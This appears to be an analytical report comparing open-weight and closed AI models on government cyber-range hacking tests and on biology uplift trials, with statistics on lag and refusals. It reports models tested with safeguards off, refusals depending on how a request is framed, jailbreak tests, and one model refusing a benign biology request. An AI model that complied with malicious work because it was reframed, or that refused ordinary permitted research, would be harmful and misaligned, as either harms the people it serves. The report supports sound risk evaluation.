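After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. One of them, Doing Life, is a small company network with the kind of protection official guidance recommends. Every machine runs antivirus software, and weaker login methods are switched off, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

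On 8 December AISI published results for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had come out in November. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that it completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Both models had the same tools and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi never refused. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

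Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that two models are equally good. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's only 20%, Kimi would still have about a 22% chance of matching or beating it when each made ten attempts. But AISI got similar results on all three of its new ranges, which strengthens the case for calling the models comparable.

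Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If failures cost the same as successes, then at three successes in every ten attempts, each success would cost about $140. That is still far less than a criminal could gain from a company's network.

Neither model could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards off. Most ranges contain a planted route that a capable model can find and follow. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, and the OpenAI models found ways in that AISI had not intended. A set-up error had given them more starting access than AISI intended, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol,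 an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

### What the lag measures

The table compares open models with the closed models they roughly matched.

| Open model | Closed model | Test | Tester | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | AISI | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | AISI | Just under 7 |
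| GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Complete exploits | Fasano and colleagues | About 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | New ranges | AISI | 4, or 5 to the publication of the weights |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened by the middle of 2026. In December AISI judged that it had stayed about the same since then. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. The last two rows suggest that open models have largely repeated them.

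A steady lag doesn't mean that open models are always nearly as good as closed ones. It measures time, and closed models can improve a great deal in four months. A long attack makes this worse, because one step that the model can't complete stops everything after it. Suppose a model completes each step with probability *q* and gets one try at each. Its chance of completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones is then:

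Chance of completing the attack = *q*³²

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds 98% of the time would complete it about 52% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But it helps explain how one OpenAI model could fail every attempt at Zero Energy while the newer ones succeeded in every completed run.

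Martin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to gain the abilities of today's leading closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model would beat Zero Energy between April and July, counting from AISI's announcement on 1 December. This estimate is extrapolated from a handful of comparisons, and one unusually large advance by a closed model could make it wrong.

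The lag can also make an open release look less important than it is. AISI and CAISI compare open models with closed models whose safeguards are off, but most people never have access to those versions. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. For criminals who couldn't get past closed models' safeguards, GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of its strength they could use, even though a closed model had reached that level four months earlier.

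### From a test network to a real one

The Last Ones range has no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so a model can make noisy mistakes that might end a real intrusion. Doing Life is more realistic because it runs antivirus software, but it has no security team to investigate. AISI cautions that "neither range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

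The Last Ones also begins with the attacker already inside the network. A real attacker has to get in first, perhaps by stealing a password or deceiving an employee, and a range like this doesn't measure how much a model would help with that.

Other differences make the tests understate the risk. A model in AISI's December test could not use the internet, whereas an attacker's model could look up documentation or download new tools. An attacker can also pick the weakest of thousands of companies. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is a low rate against a single chosen company, but an attacker with initial access to 100 companies as weakly defended as The Last Ones might expect about ten full break-ins. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

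These results are therefore better evidence about neglected networks than about well-run ones, such as that of a bank with a security team on duty at night. They suggest that a company can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled attackers as its main protection.

### People with and without a model

None of these tests compares people who had a model with people who didn't. For novices, the missing comparison matters less in hacking than in biology. A novice who could set up Kimi K3.1 Pro and the software around it should succeed on Doing Life about as often as the model does alone. The novice would presumably almost never succeed without AI, so almost all of the model's success rate would count as uplift.

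A model that completes The Last Ones once in ten runs may not raise the chance of success for an expert who could complete it unaided. It could still save the expert time, or let them attack several companies at once. A trial that recorded only whether people succeeded would not measure either effect.

In 2024, Meta tested whether an open-weight model helped people hack, and described the trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

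That result is a poor guide to newer models, because the volunteers used Llama 3 as an assistant and did the hacking themselves, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out long attacks alone. All the volunteers also worked without the model first and with it second, so practice or tiredness could have hidden a difference. The group of 31 was also too small to reveal a modest gain.

A better trial would randomly assign novices to a new open model, an older open model or no AI, and give them all the same target. The difference between the two AI groups would measure what the new release added. The trial would also measure how many novices can get such a model running, which AISI's results don't cover because its own experts set everything up.

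## Whether AI help on paper becomes success in the laboratory

Biology has a randomised trial of a kind that hacking lacks. In the summer of 2025 the research non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, half with AI and half with only the internet. AI made no detectable difference to how many finished the work. But when other researchers tested novices on biology problems at a computer, those with AI were several times more likely to answer correctly, and sometimes beat experts. How much a downloadable model could add to biological misuse depends partly on why the two results differ.

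### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial, randomly assigning 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These were closed models, but they ran without the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests.

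Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory that had all the equipment they needed. Staff told them what to produce but not how. They had to find a method and choose supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group.

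| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The closest to significance was growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without, and that difference was significant.

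Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at every later step. The results still suggest that AI helped people get started.

The cell-growing result casts some doubt on the view that hands-on skill is the main barrier. More than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet for help, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because scientists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells sterile and how healthy ones look. Far fewer managed to assemble DNA, a task that begins with planning at a computer.

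### How much nine finishers can show

Only nine people finished, so a small chance difference could have reversed the result. One more finisher in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and two more would have made the AI group's rate higher.

The statistical test gave a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The trial was small, so this doesn't rule out a benefit.

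The confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate with only the internet runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with only the internet was 6.6%, the true rate with AI could have been between about 1.6% and 17%.

The researchers expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. Far fewer did finish. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Five people finished without AI, so about 13 would have had to finish with it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

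The few who finished also seem to have been unusually able. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the next, about 2% of participants would have finished with AI and 1% without, based on multiplying the core rates in the table. The actual rates were well above that, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, and probably also because some people were good at all the tasks. Random assignment can easily put one or two more such people in one group than in the other.

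Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of any benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it less reliable than a planned one. The estimate also applies to a single task rather than the whole sequence. I think the models of mid-2025 probably gave a modest benefit, and probably not a huge one.

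Experts and leading forecasters had expected more, predicting before the results came out that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the uplift, since laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

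### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment came out two months earlier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory each had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with bacteria. None had done this kind of work before. Five used the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five used only the internet.

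Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test then confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product, a gap of one person. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that favourable to AI half the time.

An expert also helped anyone who got stuck. This may have narrowed the gap between the two groups, because the group without AI failed more often at first. It also makes the pilot a poor model of someone working alone and in secret. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

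They think researchers should spend less effort on statistical significance and more on watching where people go wrong. Their own observations support this. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem, though volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

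### Novices at a computer

The results are very different when the tasks involve no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet.

That figure is an odds ratio. AI multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about four. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. People with AI still got about five answers in six wrong, although several sets were marked strictly and required them to pick out every correct statement in a list.

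Experts had answered four of the sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 had outperformed most virologists, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have had longer.

Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners. The effect is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't fully explain it, but they make its exact size uncertain.

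The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured success. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, and that rate can't quadruple. Odds ratios don't have this limit. AI multiplied the odds of success at growing cells by about 1.8, compared with 4.16 for the computer tasks, so a gap remains, but it is smaller.

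One of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, a long virology problem, showed no benefit either. People scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this left AI with little to add. If they are right, AI helps novices largely by finding the relevant knowledge, and it helps less when knowledge isn't the obstacle. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem and some models refused to answer.

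The models in that trial ran without filters, so refusals can't explain the weaker laboratory result, but poor use of AI might. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a picture is often the easiest way to describe a failed experiment. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four hours of training beforehand may not have taught participants to ask good questions.

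Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Some of that disappointment was justified. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes a study by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. In the first step of the DNA task, which needed no hands-on skill, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested supplies had requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method.

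That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Those 12 are 21% of the original 56. So many failures that had looked like poor lab technique were due to bad planning, much of it apparently based on bad advice.

If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose workable plans may also have been better at lab work. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan, 17 still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill may still have been a major obstacle.

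A future trial could separate the two explanations by giving a third group correct written instructions. If most of that group still failed, better written advice from a model wouldn't help novices much.

### What the trials leave out

By mid-2026, researchers had published around 11 comparisons of people with and without AI on biology tasks. Only the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot took place in a laboratory, and both tested novices. The other studies asked people to answer questions or write plans, which is cheaper and safer but doesn't test whether AI helps people succeed in the laboratory.

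Some of the studies on paper included trained biologists. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. It found no significant benefit, though the biologists seemed to gain more than the students. In a 2026 Anthropic trial of 33 biologists with PhDs, those with AI earned 64% of the available marks on average, against 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that kept the judges from calling them fully workable. The two companies used different tasks, so better models may not account for the whole difference in results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also finds mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks and suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on what the user already knows.

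Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, warns in his post for METR that the trial covers only one route to harm, a novice doing established laboratory work. Trials of expert teams designing something new would be much harder to run, because researchers would struggle to recruit the teams and define success, and the work itself could be dangerous. He wants pilots of such trials to begin now.

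Righetti also thinks trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them. People can take months to learn to use a model well, and other developers need time to build tools around it. This matters more for open-weight models, because users can spend years improving their tools for a downloaded copy.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and told participants what would count as success. Staff sent DNA samples away for checking and returned the results within a day. Participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project, and they had no reason to hide. But they couldn't study at home or ask another person for help. It is unclear which set of differences matters more.

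The trial's most lasting contribution may be its baseline for how much novices can do without AI, a question on which experts had disagreed widely. Researchers can now compare newer models against that baseline. If those models raised completion by 15 percentage points, a repeat trial of the same size would have roughly a three in four chance of detecting the rise. Righetti says money is less of an obstacle than people assume, since the trial cost less than one leading set of biology questions. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another AI model costs little. It is harder to find people who can run such a trial well.

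### What newer models can do

Much of the public evidence on newer models still comes from tests at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the trial transcripts, and handled badly worded questions better. The second improvement could matter a lot for novices, who often don't know what to ask. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model scored higher on three of four sets of knowledge questions than any model SecureBio had tested before.

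Newer models are less impressive at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of working laboratories, giving them the evidence available at the time and asking them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Such a hint could come from an experienced scientist but usually not from a novice.

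LabBench probably somewhat understates the models' abilities. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that was too easy, and they marked answers against what the laboratory had decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

Everyday laboratory evidence is also messier than the evidence in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that test questions often use images chosen for scientific papers, while people at the bench deal with failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI built 100 routine tasks from raw data to test how AI agents handle this kind of evidence.

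Professional scientists seem to have the same trouble turning AI's help into results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. These scientists already have hands-on skill, so a lack of it can't be the only reason.

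### Robots at the bench

A robot could weaken the skill barrier by doing the handwork itself, which better advice can't do. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an early experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard, harmless method for copying DNA, scientists tried them and returned the data, and GPT-5 proposed another batch. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original method. Nobody steered the model's choices, but trained scientists did the bench work, so the result is better evidence of AI's value to experts than to novices.

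Many of the promising results shrank when the scientists repeated the experiments. Unlike a working exploit, a good result in biology may be luck. Each check takes another day or two, even with a procedure this fast.

The same project also tested a robot that turned written instructions into movements. With one of GPT-5's modified methods, the robot improved on its own baseline 2.1-fold, close to the 2.4-fold improvement people achieved. But it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs more precise control of liquids and temperature, and has yet to reproduce the finer points of handling cells by hand, a form of tacit knowledge.

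In a later project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, where customers control robots through software. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells and cut the cost by 40% compared with the previous best, according to The Decoder. Software checked that each design was physically possible before the robots ran it. With about 6,000 tests a round, the project was much closer to the tool-assisted search that makes AI so useful in hacking than to a novice's eight weeks of laboratory work.

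However, the task suited that approach. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains that the team chose a protein that glows green, which gives a fast, unambiguous signal. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, said that designing the best experiment is usually "a hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard to produce and to verify. Robots can run more experiments at once, but they can't make cells grow faster or turn an ambiguous result into a clear one.

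A person who downloads a model would still have to buy laboratory robots and keep them working, or find a company like Ginkgo that was willing to run the experiments. Automation has reduced the skill needed for some routine tasks in well-equipped laboratories, but there is little sign yet that it has done so for a novice working in secret.

### What a simulated laboratory can't show

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document published with the model, describes a test of how much laboratory work the model could do alone (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The company Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and check its own results, a task that represented several weeks of work. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data,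 with no guidance once a run had begun.

The simulation covers much more of the job than a set of questions does, but it assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few malicious people could use. OpenAI also says it has no threshold yet for worrying uplift, so even a high score would be hard to interpret.

A simulation can show whether a model plans sensibly and keeps track of a long project, but not whether the plan would work with real materials. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which uses a simulator to test plans for DNA work, acknowledges that the software can't capture every variation in supplies, handling and growth, and that the test doesn't measure whether models improve laboratory results.

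The missing variation matters because a simulator contains only the problems its programmers thought of. The scientists who copied a working laser didn't know that one of its leads had to be short, so they couldn't have included that problem in a simulation. A model that recovers from every simulated mistake may still be unable to help when real cells die for a reason nobody has written down.

Failure in a simulation is somewhat more informative than success. If a model can't manage a project when the supplies are perfect and the instruments always work, it will probably struggle in a real laboratory, unless the simulator caused the failure. To interpret success, researchers need to carry out the model's plans with real materials, which *BenchBench-Cloning* suggests as the next step.

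## How the same open models compare in the two fields

Most studies test open models in either hacking or biology, so an apparent difference between the fields may come only from differences in the models or testers. In 2025 OpenAI tested one open model, gpt-oss-120b, in both. Open models have improved a lot since then, but the study is still the most direct public comparison.

### One model, adapted for the worst case

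Developers had usually tested open models only in the form they planned to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead adapted versions of gpt-oss for worst-case testing in each field. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

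In biology, OpenAI compared its adapted version of gpt-oss with three open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. It used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a rough guide to what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. In hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3.

The biology tests were all sets of questions. In the hacking tests, the model had to act, either by solving puzzles from security competitions or by attacking five small cyber ranges.

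| Test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Biology: finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Biology: long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Biology: troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
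| Biology: average of four SecureBio tests | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking: professional-level puzzles | Lower | No comparison |
| Hacking: cyber ranges, without hints | Both 0% | No comparison |

In biology, gpt-oss came close to o3. It beat the human experts' score of about 20% on the long written answers but did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. In hacking, it couldn't complete any range without hints, although Wallace and colleagues rated four of the five as easy and expected a security professional to solve them all.

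Gpt-oss's stronger results in biology do not show that it was more dangerous there, because answering questions about an experiment completes much less of an attack than breaking into a network does. If the hacking tests had consisted only of questions, gpt-oss might have scored nearly as well in hacking as it did in biology.

Adapting the model also helped more in biology. The released version never refused a hacking task, but it refused every question in one biology set, so a version that answered them scored much higher. Web searches were useful in biology too, but in hacking they led to progress only 4% of the time. Most of the model's hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

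Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could raise the score on the professional puzzles. Their formula adjusts the earlier one for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

As before, *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. The new term, *α*, is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if the model keeps failing in the same way. With a 5% chance per attempt and an *α* of 0.5, a value made up for illustration, 50 attempts give about a 30% chance of at least one success, compared with 92% if the attempts were independent.

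The researchers estimated from gpt-oss's actual results that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Why OpenAI judged the added risk small

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "high" capability in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Since even the adapted gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, Wallace and colleagues placed it below the threshold too.

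*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't adapted the other open models for worst-case testing, so the study probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology, without advancing the frontier much. OpenAI published the study on 5 August 2025 and said the results had contributed to its decision to release the model. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

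That seems a reasonable reading of the biology results. The hacking results support it less directly. They show that gpt-oss was weak at hacking, but the study didn't test any other open model in hacking, so it couldn't measure how much gpt-oss added to what people could already do with open models. A model that can't complete an easy range probably doesn't add much, though.

The new open model's staying below o3 was also of limited reassurance, because OpenAI's closed models were reaching the threshold for high capability in biology at about the same time. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as highly capable in biology.

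Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with better data or tools might have drawn more capability from gpt-oss, and that some of the scores were uncertain by several percentage points. They also share the concern that small additions can build up over a series of releases.

### How far open models have moved

In hacking, the 2025 scores are out of date. About a year after gpt-oss scored zero on small cyber ranges, Kimi K3, as released, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten runs. The ranges were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is plainly large.

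Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also covers both fields. It compares Meta's model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models from 2025. With ten attempts per task, each of the four models solved between 7 and 11 of 40 security puzzles. None fully took over any of ten practice machines, even though the testers supplied the result of any step a model failed. Meta's model generally did no better than the others in either field. Meta compared it only with other open models, so the results give little indication of how close any of the four were to the best closed models.

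Open models now score well on biology questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including the company's own Beam, on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The test has 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max 59% and Beam 48.5%. Even the lowest score, 43.2%, was well above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas, which is below 33%.

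GPT-5.5, a closed model, scored 56.2% on the same questions when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. Kimi K3 scored about three points higher, but that is a difference of six questions and the two testers used different settings, so the scores don't show that Kimi K3 is better. They do suggest that the best open models know about as much routine molecular biology as a leading closed model did a few months earlier.

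Two biologists report a small informal test that points the same way in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). They asked several models to research a method for preparing patient samples, and one of the biologists graded the reports. The best reports from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The ranking could easily change, since the test had only one question and one grader, and DeepSeek's score fell to 60% on a lower effort setting. But the test does show why a biologist with no harmful purpose might switch to an open model.

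Open models look somewhat weaker on biology tasks that take many steps on a computer. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on data analysis and found that open models often produced a workable process but were less consistent than closed ones and more often failed to deliver the final file. It suggests that the main problem may be weaker planning and error recovery rather than a lack of biological knowledge. Similar weaknesses held gpt-oss back in hacking.

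The gap varies by task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that included writing instructions for a laboratory robot. On the robot task, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 73%, the same as GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100%. Human experts averaged 20%, but they were at a disadvantage because they had to write code, and some of their errors were in programming rather than biology.

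### Ability in hacking, willingness in biology

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers both fields, but CAISI evaluated the model differently in each. In hacking, it measured what the model could do. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available capabilities on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. It solved 39.3% of a set of difficult security puzzles, while the two closed models solved 48.4% and 70.5%.

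CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on how a person describes the work.

CAISI's biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI's general science tests do check accuracy, but they mix biology with physics and chemistry, so they don't show how accurate the model is in biology alone.

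A long, specific answer can still be wrong. In the laboratory trial of novices, many people wasted time on plans that could never have worked, some of which apparently came from AI. A test that rewards relevant detail could give such a plan a high score. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites another study, SPIKE-Bench, in which a model's refusals did not reliably indicate how risky its protein designs appeared to be.

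CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can remove an open model's refusals. The results don't show what someone could learn from a modified copy. That depends on whether the copy's answers are correct.

SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, has the same limit, because a model that answers every dangerous question may still give useless answers. Its 398 prompts about dangerous or sensitive biology cover a much wider range than CAISI's 30 hacking requests, and SecureBio found that none of the open models it tested refused even half of them. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) regard refusal tests and uplift trials as complementary.

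### Who tests what

Governments have published much more about open models' hacking abilities than about their biology abilities. UK AISI and CAISI focused their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on hacking, and AISI's December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came from cyber ranges. The gap may partly reflect what governments choose to publish rather than what they test. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results stayed inside the government for months. Officials might also have good reasons not to disclose which dangerous biology questions a model answers correctly.

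Closed models often get closer outside scrutiny in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes pre-release tests of several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. The testers gave it question sets and computer tasks, and virologists questioned it by hand. It scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also found that an early version with its outside filters switched off refused only about 2% of requests in one dangerous task. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

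Open models can get this kind of scrutiny too, since SecureBio tested gpt-oss before its release. More recently, Reflection AI itself ran SecureBio's tests on Beam and reported on the model's hacking ability. It rated the risk from Beam "Limited" in both fields, meaning the model did not materially expand the threat beyond comparable open models.

### No public lag for biology

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, but there is no comparable public estimate for biology. SecureBio says that open models are around four months behind, but it appears to mean in general ability. The research group Epoch AI has published a similar figure for general ability. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled data.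 That is a generous standard, and Epoch also notes that AI companies hold back some of their most capable models, so the real gap is probably larger.

On the molecular biology test, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% in April, and Kimi K3, which came out in July, scored slightly higher. That suggests, very roughly, that open models trail closed ones by about three months or less in the knowledge this test measures. But this estimate rests on one pair of models and scores from two testers. For its hacking estimate, AISI ran the same tasks itself on several open and closed models.

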